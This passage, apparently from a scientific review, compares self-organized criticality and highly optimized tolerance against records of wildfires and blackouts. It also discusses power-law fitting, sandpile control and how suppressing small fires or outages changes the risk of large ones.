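Advance information can help even more, because it lets a controller act before a disturbance arrives. Chandra and colleagues mention sight, hearing and daily rhythms as ways organisms get it. Disturbances that nearly repeat themselves are also partly predictable, though one that has never occurred before has no such pattern to exploit. *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer* (2025) derives a version of Bode's integral for a controller that estimates and cancels nearly repeating disturbances, and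 uses time delays to avoid the usual trade-off.

Doyle's later work concerns systems built from parts that are either slow or inaccurate. A nerve of a given thickness can hold a few large fibres, which carry signals quickly but transmit little information, or many small ones, which are slower but more precise. Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, study how a mountain biker can be both fast and accurate with such nerves. The rider uses fast reflexes for bumps, which come without warning, and slower, more precise planning for the trail, which is visible ahead.

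In their model, the worst error from each task is the delay that remains after subtracting any advance warning, plus 1/(2<sup>R</sup> − 1), where *R* is the number of bits the nerve carries per time step. Suppose a fast nerve has a delay of 1 step and carries 2 bits per step, a slow nerve of the same thickness has a delay of 4 steps and carries 8 bits per step, and the rider can see the trail 4 steps ahead. The table shows the sum of the errors from the two tasks, and its last column shows what happens if fog hides the trail.

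| Nerves | Total error, trail visible | Total error, trail hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fast for both tasks | 1.67 | 2.67 |
| Slow for both tasks | 4.01 | 8.01 |
| Fast for bumps, slow for the trail | 1.34 | 5.34 |

The mixed design is best in the conditions it suits, which Nakahira and colleagues call a diversity-enabled sweet spot. But in fog it does twice as badly as the design with two fast nerves, so diversity itself can make a system robust yet fragile.

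Nakahira and colleagues tested the model with volunteers who used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. When the volunteers faced both bumps and bends, their errors were similar to the sum of their errors with each alone. But the correlation was only 0.57, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the errors add exactly. In a second experiment, with four people, added delay and reduced precision increased the errors roughly as the model predicted.

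*Internal Feedback in Biological Control* (2021) adds that a system with varied parts also needs an architecture that gives each part a suitable task. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) suggest a similar arrangement for robots in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a workshop report to which Doyle contributed. Control would be divided among layers that range from millisecond reflexes to long-term planning.

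## Records of real fires and blackouts tested against the models

The forest fire model and the PLR model predict how common fires of each size should be, which Bode's integral does not. Supporters of self-organized criticality (SOC) and supporters of highly optimized tolerance (HOT) have each reported good matches between their models and records of real fires and blackouts.

### Four fire catalogues

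The SOC claim came first. Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998), in *Forest fires*, reported that fire sizes follow power laws over many orders of magnitude. They used four catalogues:

| Catalogue | Period | Number of fires |
|---|---|---|
| US Fish and Wildlife Service land | 1986–1995 | 4,284 |
| Western United States, large fires known from tree rings | 1150–1960 | 120 |
| Alaskan boreal forest | 1990–1991 | 164 |
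| Australian Capital Territory | 1926–1991 | 298 |

They pointed out that a simple SOC forest model behaves similarly, although it leaves out most of what affects a real fire. They also concluded that if one power law covers all sizes, foresters can calculate the risk of large fires from counts of small and medium ones, as seismologists do with earthquakes.

Doyle and Carlson fitted the PLR model to the same catalogues in 2000. For a forest, the geometry of firebreaks gives the model an α of ½. This fixed the curve's slope in advance, so the data determined only its height, the point where it flattens among the smallest fires, and its upper end. The curve passed very close to the data for the 4,284 fires and fit the other three catalogues about as well. A curve with α = ⅔ clearly did not fit the data.

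The SOC forest model has an α of about 0.15, or 0.19 in later, larger simulations. An α of ½ means one fire of at least 100 km² for every 32 of at least 0.1 km², while an α of 0.15 means one for every three. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody built the SOC model to get the exponent right, but they object that people had used its supposed fit to argue for SOC. *The Random Domino Automaton on the Bethe Lattice and Power-Law Cluster-Size Distributions*, from December 2025, calls the model obviously oversimplified but credits it with reproducing some properties of real wildfires well.

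Doyle and Carlson also examined 130,000 web files that 591 users at Boston University downloaded in 1994 and 1995. Many websites at the time were little more than documents split into a chain of files. The PLR model gives α = 1 for such a chain, which also matched the data closely.

Doyle and Carlson admit that nobody had laid out American forests or the early web to minimize an average loss. But they argue that each data set pools many forests or websites, and that a good fit requires only that their departures from the best design be roughly unrelated. A harder problem is that fires from before people managed the land seem to have about the same exponent as recent ones. If deliberate firebreaks had produced the exponent, the older fires should have a different one. Doyle and Carlson suggest that any barrier that stops an expanding front of fire, natural or artificial, has the same geometry.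 This would explain the exponent, but it drops the assumption that a designer decides where the barriers go.

### Los Padres National Forest

Carlson and Doyle later joined fire researchers to study a more complete record. In *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance*, Moritz, Morais and colleagues (2005) analyzed fires in Los Padres National Forest, which covers 8,700 km² of mostly shrubland in coastal California. About 800 fires burned 9,900 km² there between 1911 and 1995. The 15 largest accounted for half of that area, and the 124 largest for 90 per cent. The median fire burned 0.8 km², and the mean was 12 km².

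Moritz and colleagues used a form of the PLR curve with an upper limit:

*P*(*l*) = *A*[(*C* + *l*)<sup>−α</sup> − (*C* + *L*)<sup>−α</sup>]

Here *P*(*l*) is the share of fires of size *l* or more, *C* is the size below which the curve flattens, *L* is the largest possible fire, and *A* is a scaling constant. For Los Padres they set *C* to 0.1 km² and *L* to 1,000 km², close to the smallest and largest fires on record. The table shows the formula's results for three values of α if no fire is smaller than 0.1 km².

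| | Median fire (km²) | Average fire (km²) | Share of burned area in the 15 largest of 800 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Padres record | 0.8 | 12 | 50% |
| α = 0.15 (SOC forest model) | 3.9 | 68 | 24% |
| α = ½ (PLR model, two dimensions) | 0.7 | 14 | 58% |
| α = 1 (PLR model, one dimension) | 0.3 | 1.6 | 57% |

An α of ½ clearly fits best of the three. Doyle and Carlson had reported in 2000 that Californian brush fires fit α = 1. They attributed this to unusually rugged terrain, which might lower the effective dimension of the landscape, and counted it in favour of HOT. But Los Padres (last row) is also rugged and mostly covered in brush, and its fires fit α = ½. The two records may differ in other ways, but a dimension chosen after seeing the data gives a theory little support.

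Moritz and colleagues reject predicting large fires by extending a plain power law from smaller ones. Large fires in this region tend to coincide with Santa Ana winds, which bring hot, very dry air at up to 80 km/h, while other factors may control the small ones. A plain power law also sets no upper limit on fire size, so it can badly misjudge the chance of the largest fires.

### The HFire simulation

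A good fit does not show what produced the curve. To investigate this, Moritz and colleagues used HFire, a program that simulates fires on a real landscape over centuries. They applied it to the Santa Monica Mountains, about 900 km² of similar shrubland in southern California, divided into cells 100 metres wide. The simulation has these rules:

- On average, eight fires start each year, at random times and with equal chance everywhere.
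- A standard set of equations gives the speed at which each fire spreads, based on slope, weather and vegetation.
- The weather comes from records of several hundred ordinary days, interrupted by four spells of Santa Ana winds a year that last four days each.
- A fire goes out wherever it spreads more slowly than about 120 metres an hour. This roughly represents both firefighting and natural causes.
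- Burned vegetation grows back year by year, through the stages usual for its type.

Moritz and colleagues based the number of ignitions, the number of Santa Ana spells and the speed threshold on local fire histories and published research. In a 500-year simulation, the average interval between fires at a given place was a realistic 33 years, and the fires were compact, like real ones. Their sizes matched the Los Padres record almost perfectly except for the two largest fires. This exception makes sense because the largest fire in Los Padres burned 890 km², about the size of the entire simulated area. With a suitable upper limit, the PLR curve with α = ½ fits both the simulated and the real fires.

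HFire contains no optimization, since it has no designer, no budget and no process that selects for landscapes that burn less. Moritz and colleagues suggest that plants and fire have shaped each other over a long time, leaving vegetation well suited to the usual fires, and that HFire may capture this result because it starts from maps of present vegetation. They say that their findings do not prove that HOT structures these landscapes, and that no selection process is known to act on whole ecosystems. They also write that HOT can apply without optimization, which makes the theory easier to reconcile with wild land but harder to test.

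Another difficulty is that HFire produces a heavy tail with evenly spread ignitions, while the optimized forest did not. A simpler explanation for the tail is that conditions vary from fire to fire. Most fires start in ordinary weather and soon go out, but a few burn during Santa Ana winds, when fire can cross land that would normally stop it. The PLR model leaves out this variation because its events differ only in their probability and in the protection against them.

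The match also depends on the vegetation. When Moritz and colleagues let a flammable non-native grass cover the ground for the first few years after a fire, most new ignitions spread easily. The shrubs could not recover before the next fire, so the grass took over more land, until most fires burned nearly the whole landscape. The exponent fell, and very large fires were more common than the PLR curve predicts. This resembles the fragility in HOT, but flammable grass would make fires larger in almost any model, whether or not the original vegetation was well adapted.

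### Blackouts

The case for SOC in blackouts includes their timing as well as their sizes. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) studied 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. Power companies had to report an incident if, for example, more than 50,000 customers lost service for at least an hour. Carreras and colleagues measured size by energy, power and number of customers, and found a power-law tail with each measure.

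They then looked for memory in the series by calculating its Hurst exponent, which is 0.5 if the size of past blackouts is unrelated to the size of later ones, and higher if periods of severe blackouts tend to persist. The exponent was about 0.6 over intervals of 100 to 3,000 days, which indicates a moderate memory. For comparison, they simulated a sandpile and adjusted the supply of grains so that slides were as frequent as blackouts. After they rescaled the sizes, the sandpile had a very similar size distribution and a similar memory. They caution that there is no unequivocal test for SOC.

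Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, explain how a grid might reach a critical point. Demand grows and companies save money by using existing lines more fully, so the grid moves closer to its limits. Blackouts lead engineers to upgrade it, which moves it away again. These opposing pressures could hold the grid near a critical point without anyone intending it, and a simulated grid with both pressures did settle there. The values that Dobson and colleagues collected for real blackouts, expressed as cumulative exponents, range from 0.3 to 1.0 in North America and from 0.6 to 0.9 in Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

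Weron and Simonsen (2006), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, analyzed a longer record, covering 19 years of North American blackouts, and found more long gaps between blackouts than an exponential distribution allows. The number of blackouts also varied with the season. Carreras and colleagues had found that the gaps followed an exponential distribution, as they would if the triggers came at random, and concluded that the memory must come from the state of the grid. If the triggers are not random, they could be responsible for some of the memory, and Weron and Simonsen question whether SOC is the right model for blackouts.

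HOT has had mixed success with blackouts. Stubna and Fowler (2003), in *An Application of the Highly Optimized Tolerance Model to Electrical Blackouts*, compared the model with a 15-year record from the western United States. The model closely fitted the number of megawatts lost but not the number of customers affected. A design that minimizes one kind of loss need not minimize the other, so they concluded that the assumption of optimal protection does not hold in general when there is more than one measure of size. A modified model that allows for misplaced resources could fit both measures reasonably well, though the extra freedom makes the fit less impressive. They also found it hard to decide how the model should relate resources to losses in a grid, because nothing about a grid suggests a value for β as simply as a forest's geometry does.

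### Why a straight line is weak evidence

All these comparisons depend on judging whether data follow a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, show how easily a logarithmic plot can mislead. They drew 100 random values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three samples looked roughly straight on the plot.

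The fitted slope can also be wrong. Clauset and colleagues generated 10,000 values from a power law whose exponent, expressed as α + 1, was 2.5. Lines fitted to histograms of the values gave exponents of only 1.2 to 1.5, and the calculated margins of error did not reveal the error. Lines fitted to cumulative plots gave much closer exponents, about 2.4 to 2.6.

Their own method first estimates the exponent and the smallest size at which the power law holds. They then generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measure how far each lies from its own best-fit power law. The *p*-value is the share of artificial data sets that fit worse than the real one. If *p* is 0.1 or less, they reject the power law. Finally, they check whether another distribution fits better.

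The table gives their results for three of the 24 data sets they tested, with the exponents converted to α.

| Data | Events | Events in the fitted tail | α | *p* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfires on US federal land, 1986–1996 | 203,785 | 521 (very uncertain) | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.05 | Rejected; a power law with a cut-off fits much better |
| US blackouts by customers affected, 1984–2002 | 211 | 59 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 0.62 | Not rejected, but other distributions fit about as well |
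| Web downloads at a research laboratory, one day in 1996 | 226,386 | 6,794 | 1.48 ± 0.05 | Below 0.01 | Rejected, though no alternative fits better |

The result for fires agrees with Moritz and colleagues' argument that the curve needs an upper limit. Blackouts pass the test, but this means little because the tail has only 59 events. Clauset and colleagues could not rule out an exponential distribution, so this record does not establish that blackout sizes have a heavy tail. The web downloads have a steeper tail than the one Doyle and Carlson found at Boston University, where α = 1. Doyle and Carlson expected tails to steepen as websites made more use of links, but these downloads fail the test, so no single exponent describes them well.

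Of the 24 data sets, only the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick* gave a truly convincing power law. In practice, an engineer may only need to know that the tail is heavy. But the exact form matters for events larger than any on record, because two distributions that fit the existing data equally well can give very different odds for such events.

The exponent also varies with the range of sizes researchers fit. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality*, the 2025 comparison of published data sets, lists four estimates for fires and four for blackouts. The table gives them as values of α.

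| | Orders of magnitude fitted | α |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | 0.5 | 1.20 |
| Fires | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| Fires | 3.8 | 0.76 |
| Fires | 4.0 | 0.53 |
| Blackouts | 1.5 | 1.30 |
| Blackouts | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Blackouts | 1.7 | 0.35 |
| Blackouts | 2.4 | 0.78 |

For fires, the estimate falls as the range grows, and is close to HOT's ½ for the widest range. An upper limit on fire size can explain at least part of this trend. If fires follow the PLR curve with α = ½, few of those between a tenth of the maximum size and the maximum come close to the limit, so a plain power law fitted to that range by Clauset and colleagues' method would have an α of about 1.1. Their figure of 1.2 therefore does not necessarily conflict with Doyle and Carlson's ½. The estimates for blackouts show no such pattern and vary too much to support either theory.

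### Different mechanisms with the same exponent

Even an exact measurement of α would not identify the cause. Dobson and colleagues describe cascades as a branching process, in which each failure can cause further failures. A cascade dies out if each failure causes fewer than one more on average, but it may grow until it has affected nearly everything if the average is above one. At exactly one, the critical point, the total number of failures follows a power law with α = ½ for a very wide class of such processes. Five blackout models that Dobson and colleagues list, from simple branching to simulated power flows, have exponents between 0.4 and 0.6.

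The PLR model also gives an α of ½ for forests. Finding that value in fire records is therefore evidence against the SOC forest model, which gives 0.15, but not against every theory that involves a critical point.

A power law with this exponent can also arise without design or a critical point. If a fire doubles in size every hour and has a 29 per cent chance of going out before each doubling, about half of all fires survive two doublings. The number of fires that reach a given size therefore halves with each fourfold increase in that size, which is a power law with α = ½. Real fires seldom grow this regularly, but the example shows that the exponent alone is weak evidence of what produced it.

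Cascades do not always produce a power law. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, set out to reconcile studies that found power laws in simulated blackouts with later ones that found mostly very small and very large blackouts and few in between. The distribution of sizes depends on how much overload the lines can tolerate and on the rules for how overloaded lines fail. A grid could therefore be prone to very large cascades without the size distribution that either theory predicts.

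No single exponent applies everywhere, either. *Wilderness shapes contemporary fire size distributions* (Haire, McGarigal and Miller, 2013) examined fires in the western United States from 1984 to 2007. Large fires became less dominant towards the interior of wilderness areas in parts of the Southwest, but more dominant in the Sierra Nevada and the Northern Rockies.

### Observations that could separate the theories

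Longer records of event sizes are unlikely to help distinguish HOT from SOC. The theories differ more clearly on where large events begin and what happens when the triggers change.

In an optimized forest, the largest fires start where sparks are rare, because protection there is thin. Researchers could check this with a catalogue that records where each fire began. But finding this pattern would not be enough to show that a forest is optimized, since trees in a SOC forest also grow thicker where lightning seldom strikes. A change in the ignitions, such as extra sparks from a new power line, would be a better test. It can immediately make large fires more common in a forest optimized for an uneven pattern of sparks, but not in a SOC forest that lightning has struck evenly.

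HFire would allow a similar experiment on a computer. Moritz and colleagues spread their ignitions evenly, but in real mountains, people and lightning probably start more fires in some places than in others. If the vegetation has adapted to this pattern, a simulation with realistic ignitions should have fewer large fires than one with the same number of ignitions spread evenly. If the two runs give the same distribution of fire sizes, adaptation to the usual ignition sites can't explain the heavy tail.

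Carlson's research group also proposes, in *Forest Fires* (Complex Systems at UCSB), comparing the shapes of burned areas. Real fires in the Santa Monica Mountains are fairly compact, which counts against the model of a random forest at the critical density, where fires burn ragged clusters. But the fires simulated by HFire are also compact, so a compact shape is not good evidence of optimization.

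Most studies of SOC in power grids look only at blackout sizes, as *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) points out. It adds the times between blackouts and the predictability of large ones as further tests. Another approach is to compare blackout triggers, the equivalent of sparks in a forest fire. Dobson and colleagues observe that the events in a large blackout are often rare or unanticipated because engineers have already prepared for the likely ones, which is close to what HOT predicts.

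However, Carreras and colleagues found that the 212 blackouts related to weather had the same distribution of sizes as the others. Bad weather is one of the most familiar threats to a grid, so under HOT the grid should be best protected against it and losses should be smaller. Under SOC, the trigger hardly matters, because the size of a blackout depends on how close the grid is to its limits. The result favours SOC only weakly, because "weather" includes both ordinary thunderstorms and rare ice storms, and the reporting thresholds exclude the small outages in which protection worked. A better test would need records of every outage, with its trigger and the load on the grid just beforehand, to show whether large blackouts follow rare triggers or heavy loads.

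## Simulations and field comparisons in which small failures are suppressed

Simulations can show what would happen in a model if more of the small failures were prevented, which a record of past failures cannot. Landscapes where crews have put out small fires for decades offer a rougher test.

Self-organized criticality (SOC) and highly optimized tolerance (HOT) give different answers about what happens when small failures are suppressed. In SOC, load that enters the system must eventually leave, so stopping small slides on a sandpile without removing any grains leaves more for later slides to carry off. Rarer lightning has a similar effect in the forest fire model, leading to fewer but larger fires. Both models suggest that stored-up load will make later events larger.

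Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) involves no buildup over time, such as the accumulation of fuel when small fires are suppressed. In the PLR model, reducing the losses from common events takes resources. If the designer takes them from the protection against rare events, the rare events do more damage. If the designer has new resources, the rare events do the same damage as before. HOT alone therefore does not imply that preventing small events makes big ones larger. Moving resources also has a faster effect than fuel buildup, since a district that loses its fire crew is exposed the same day, while fuel takes years to accumulate.

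### Upgrades that follow blackouts

Benjamin Carreras, David Newman, Ian Dobson and colleagues have studied the question in power grids using a simulation called OPA. (This Newman is not the Mark Newman who proposed COLD designs.) OPA includes growing demand and upgrades to the lines that fail in a blackout, two opposing pressures that can hold a grid near a critical point. Each simulated day, demand also varies randomly and lines fail at random. An overloaded line may also fail, shifting its power to other lines.

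*Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation* (Newman, Carreras and colleagues, 2011) used such a simulation to test ways of preventing blackouts. In one test, no line failed until a minimum number were overloaded, which imitated operators who can deal with overloads on a few lines but not on many at once. This made small blackouts rarer but large ones more common. Other measures can make blackouts of every size rarer, but the ratio of large to small ones may stay the same because the grid settles into a new balance still close to its limits.

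Preventing small blackouts can backfire because engineers strengthen the lines that fail in them. If operators prevent a small blackout, the lines that would have failed stay as they are while demand keeps growing, and the grid has less spare capacity when many lines overload together.

*Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts* (2020) reports the opposite experiment. The reference version of the OPA grid had an average of 0.3 blackouts a day. Random bursts of demand made blackouts more frequent but smaller on average. The average size fell partly because the bursts added many small blackouts to the count, but each extra blackout also led to upgrades, which lowered the overall stress on the grid.

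These results depend on the assumption that engineers strengthen lines only after a blackout. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* added several kinds of proactive maintenance to the usual repairs in its own model, and this maintenance suppressed large blackouts. A utility that strengthens lines after averted blackouts could likewise prevent small failures without making larger ones more likely.

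### Sandpiles with a controller

The sandpile model can be used to calculate what a control measure can and can't change. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, simulated a sandpile on a random network of a million nodes, each with three neighbours. A node is full when it holds two grains, and a third makes it topple and send one grain to each neighbour. Every grain that moves has a 5 per cent chance of disappearing, which replaces the loss of grains at the edge of a grid. A controller can influence only where new grains land, steering them away from full nodes to avoid cascades or towards full nodes to trigger them.

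Each toppling moves three grains and removes 0.15 of a grain on average. Balancing the arrival of new grains therefore takes an average of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, topplings per grain added. The controller can change how the topplings are divided among cascades, but not this average. The table compares two policies that Noël and colleagues simulated. Its last three rows follow from their formulas, the last of which is approximate.

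| | Controller avoids cascades | Controller triggers cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new grains that start a cascade | 5% | 99% |
| Average topplings per new grain | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Average size of the cascades that occur | 133 topplings | 6.7 topplings |
| Further topplings caused by each toppling after the first | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The pile is critical when the number in the last row reaches one. Avoiding cascades therefore pushes it towards its critical point, and in the simulations this gave the distribution of cascade sizes a heavier tail. Triggering cascades moved the pile away from that point and made large ones rarer, but it also caused many more small ones.

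Which policy is better depends on how damage grows with cascade size. If damage is proportional to the number of topplings, avoidance is better, because the average damage is the same and there are more quiet days. Noël and colleagues give large cascades extra weight, for instance by letting damage grow as the size to the power 1.5, and count each quiet day as a benefit. For many settings, the best policy then lies between the extremes. As with COLD designs, the best choice changes when a single large loss is considered worse than many small ones.

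A controller can do better by removing grains. *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (de Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this option mathematically. Before each new grain lands, the controller may remove one grain for a fixed penalty, and tries to keep the long-run total of penalties and topplings as low as possible.

For a strip one site wide, the best policy has been proved for every removal cost. On a strip of nine sites, a grain that lands in the middle causes 12.5 topplings on average, and one that lands on an end site causes 4.5, because the middle grain has farther to go to leave the strip. If removing a grain costs more than 12.5 topplings, the controller should never intervene. If it costs between 10 and 12.5, she should remove grains only from the middle site. As the cost falls further, she should remove them from a wider stretch around the middle.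 Below a cost of one toppling, she should remove a grain every time, which stops slides altogether.

Preventing slides in this way does not enlarge later ones, because the grains leave by another route. Choosing where to remove grains is harder on a square grid. In *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model*, de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout (2026) found that, for a square block of full sites, the best sites to empty are a compromise between shrinking the largest slides and shrinking as many slides as possible.

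### Links between neighbouring grids

A grid's owner can also prevent some small cascades by disconnecting it from neighbouring grids. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, simulated sandpiles on two networks of 2,000 nodes each and varied the share of nodes linked to the other network.

Raising this share from 0.1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent cut the chance of a cascade across more than half of a network by about 70 per cent. The neighbouring network absorbed load that would otherwise have caused more topplings in the first. Above that share, the chance rose again, because cascades crossed between the networks more easily and the extra links increased the load that the networks could hold.

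Small cascades, of up to about 50 topplings, became steadily more common as links were added. An owner who judged the network by its small failures would therefore keep it isolated, and would have more large failures than with a moderate number of links.

The number of links between the networks that best protected each one was not best for the two together, because cascades that spread across both grew larger with every increase in links. To find out why, Brummitt and colleagues rewired existing links to the other network instead of adding new ones, keeping capacity the same. The largest combined cascades then did not grow significantly, which suggests that the extra load mattered more than the connection itself.

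They also ran the sandpile on maps of two real grids in the south-eastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them. Adding eight more links reduced the largest cascades within an individual grid. But the sandpile does not model the laws of electric current, so the 7.5 per cent figure does not show how many lines to build.

### Southern California and Baja California

The best field evidence comes from wildfires. In 1983 the geographer Richard Minnich compared shrubland on both sides of the border between California, where crews had long fought fires, and Mexico, where they mostly had not. The California Fire Science Consortium's *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Baja California* (2011) summarizes his results. Satellite images from 1972 to 1980 showed that about 8 per cent of the shrubland had burned on each side, but Mexico had twice as many fires, so its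 average fire was about half as large.

Minnich concluded that only fire management could explain the difference. On this view, frequent small fires in Mexico leave a patchwork of young and old brush, and the young patches stop later fires. In California, crews put out the small fires, so the brush grows into large, old stands that burn all at once.

However, the two sides also differed in weather. North of the border, two-thirds of the burning by area happened after 1 September, in the season of the hot, dry Santa Ana winds. In Baja California, only about a fifth of the fires burned in the autumn. Nine years is also a short period for comparing rare large fires, and the range of fire sizes during those years was similar on both sides.

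Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999), in *Reexamining Fire Suppression Impacts on Brushland Fire Regimes*, used fire records from nine California counties to test whether suppression had caused larger fires. If it had, fires should have become larger over the century, especially after 1950, when firefighting became more effective. The table shows four of the counties.

| County | Fires, 1910–1950 | Fires, 1951–1997 | Average size, 1910–1950 (hectares) | Average size, 1951–1997 (hectares) |
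|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 357 | 1,392 | 827 | 360 |
| San Diego | 456 | 770 | 939 | 544 |
| Ventura | 143 | 172 | 1,568 | 1,508 |
| Monterey | 102 | 129 | 1,220 | 1,998 |

No county had a statistically significant increase in average fire size, and the rise in Monterey could easily be due to chance. The decreases in Los Angeles and San Diego are significant, but they partly reflect more small fires along roads and better reporting. When Keeley and colleagues looked only at fires of more than 1,000 hectares, they found no trend. The largest tenth of fires accounted for 75 per cent of the burned area up to 1950 and 79 per cent afterwards.

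They also mapped the age of the brush that large fires had burned in the Santa Monica Mountains. Brush between 11 and 20 years old made up 38 per cent of it, more than any other age class. This shows that young brush can carry a large fire, but age may still matter, because the figure also depends on how much brush of each age there was. For most of the region's shrubland, the estimated chance of burning is about 2.4 per cent a year for 20-year-old brush and 4.9 per cent for 60-year-old brush. The risk grows slowly with age, and in a strong Santa Ana wind fire crosses brush of any age.

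Large fires also occurred before organized firefighting. In *Large, high-intensity fire events in southern California shrublands*, Keeley and Zedler (2009) collected more than 100 nineteenth-century newspaper reports. They describe an 1878 fire that burned about 24,000 hectares and an 1889 fire that they believe was the largest in Californian history. Supporters of the patchwork theory dispute the map of the 1878 fire. Keeley and Zedler found no significant change over 130 years in the frequency of fires larger than 10,000 hectares. Four of the eight recorded fires larger than 50,000 hectares occurred in the five years before the paper, which they tentatively attribute to extreme drought.

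They also built a grid model, related to the forest fire model, to see whether a patchwork would maintain itself. Sites could not burn until they reached a minimum age, which should favour Minnich's theory. But a patchwork with a plausible range of ages developed only when something sharply limited the spread of each fire and ignitions were extremely common. Otherwise patches tended to merge, because neighbouring sites that burned in the same fire became ready to burn again at the same time. In such a landscape, letting small fires burn does not reliably prevent large ones.

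Suppression may even protect these shrublands. As people start more fires, brush that burns too often is replaced by flammable non-native grasses, a change that made fires larger in the HFire simulation. Keeley and colleagues argue that firefighting helps offset this.

### Fuel in conifer forests

Keeley and colleagues accept that fire suppression has increased the potential for catastrophic fires in many conifer forests of the western United States. Fires there used to burn along the ground, thinning the forest without killing most of the large trees. Because these mild fires are easy to put out, crews excluded fire almost completely for decades, and dead wood and young trees accumulated. In the shrublands, however, natural fires kill everything above ground, and crews never managed to exclude fire.

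Some researchers question this account even for conifers. *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem, a Solution, or Neither?* (2026) found no relationship between the number of years since a grove last burned and the percentage of a later fire that was severe. It also found that fire of every severity was still less common than before suppression began in 1910, despite the large fires of the past decade. The paper attributes wildfire behaviour mainly to climate and weather.

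This kind of comparison can miss an effect of fuel, because the groves that have gone longest without fire may also burn least readily, for example because they are damp. It also measures how severely the trees burned, not how far the fire spread. The question remains open partly because data are scarce. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* (2025) notes that long-term monitoring of the effects of fire suppression is still rare after more than a century of suppression in the United States and Canada.

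### The fires that crews cannot put out

Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno (2009), who support the patchwork theory, also point out in *A probabilistic view of chaparral and forest fire regimes in southern California* that fires left to burn used to spread for months, mostly in normal weather. Crews can put out a fire in normal weather but often not in a gale, so under suppression a larger share of the burning happens on the worst days, even if no fuel has accumulated.

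An invented example shows how suppressing mild fires changes the statistics. Each year a district has 90 mild fires that burn 10 hectares each, 10 per cent of that area severely, and 10 wind-driven fires that burn 100 hectares each, 60 per cent of that area severely. Crews then prevent 90 per cent of the mild fires but can do nothing about the wind-driven ones. The severely burned area falls from 690 to 609 hectares, but its share of all burned land rises from 36 to 56 per cent. The average fire is much worse because most of the mild fires are gone, although no fire is larger or hotter than before.

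Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this the suppression bias and measured it by simulation in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*. They did 40 runs of 1,000 ignitions, and each ignition had its own weather. They simulated every fire with no suppression and with four kinds of suppression, at 25 levels of dryness and, separately, at 25 levels of fuel. Under the most aggressive kind of suppression, crews reached each fire within an hour.

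This suppression more than doubled the average share of a fire that burned severely, compared with no suppression. Average severity, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose by 0.21, as much as it would from 102 years of the drying expected from climate change or from 102 years of fuel accumulation. The largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent without suppression. In US records, the figure is 98 per cent.

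The total burned area was smaller with suppression, but it grew faster as conditions became drier. It doubled every 14 years, compared with every 39 years without suppression, because drier weather produced more fires that crews could not stop.

Stored-up load played no part in this, because each simulated fire started with the same fuel whatever had burned before. Suppression also could not enlarge any fire, because the program calculated how far a fire would spread without crews and then reduced that distance. It made the size distribution far more unequal only by shrinking the milder fires. A heavy tail in the records of a well-protected region may therefore come partly from the protection, a mechanism closer to thin protection than to SOC. However, the contrast between 91 and 4 per cent is probably too large, because the simulated landscape had no gaps in its fuel. Unsuppressed fires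 that would have stayed small on real land could keep growing for as long as the weather allowed.

Kreider and colleagues also tried the reverse policy, which they call progressive suppression. Crews skipped the initial attack and fought intense burning harder than mild burning, up to the intensity at which firefighting fails. The share that burned severely was about 15 to 17 per cent lower than with no suppression. They acknowledge that the policy may be unsafe or impractical, especially near homes, and that it would mean more days of light smoke.

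Suppression may limit large fires as well as small ones. In a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) found that strong active firefighting cut the burned area by up to about 89 per cent. Large fires made up 82 to 85 per cent of the burned area without suppression and a smaller share with it, so suppression in the model must have limited large fires too. Real crews may not be able to do this in the worst weather.

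### Fuel, selection and exposure

Losses can also rise because more people build where fires burn. In California's shrublands, losses of life and property rose from decade to decade although fires had not become larger, and Keeley and colleagues regard the spread of housing into the brush as a key cause of the destruction. Successful firefighting may encourage people to build there by making it seem safe, but the records of fire size do not test this.

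The word "suppression" thus covers three different effects:

| | More fuel | Selection | More exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Dead wood and dense growth build up | Mild fires become rarer, severe ones do not | More homes stand where fires burn |
| Time it takes | Years to decades | None | Years to decades |
| Effect on a fire in the worst weather | It can be larger or more intense | None | The same fire destroys more |
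| Evidence to look for | Fires are worse where none has burned for a long time | Average severity rises, but severe fires are no more common | Losses rise faster than burned area |

Only the build-up of fuel is a case of stored load. Suppressing small events stores load only if those events would have removed something that large events need, and nothing else removes it. Sandpiles whose grains leave only through cascades meet this condition, as does a power grid that engineers strengthen only after blackouts. Forests that used to have frequent, mild fires are the most plausible real case. The effect is weak or absent where something other than load limits large events, as wind does in the shrublands. People can also prevent the build-up, for example by burning off fuel in safe weather or strengthening a power line before it fails.

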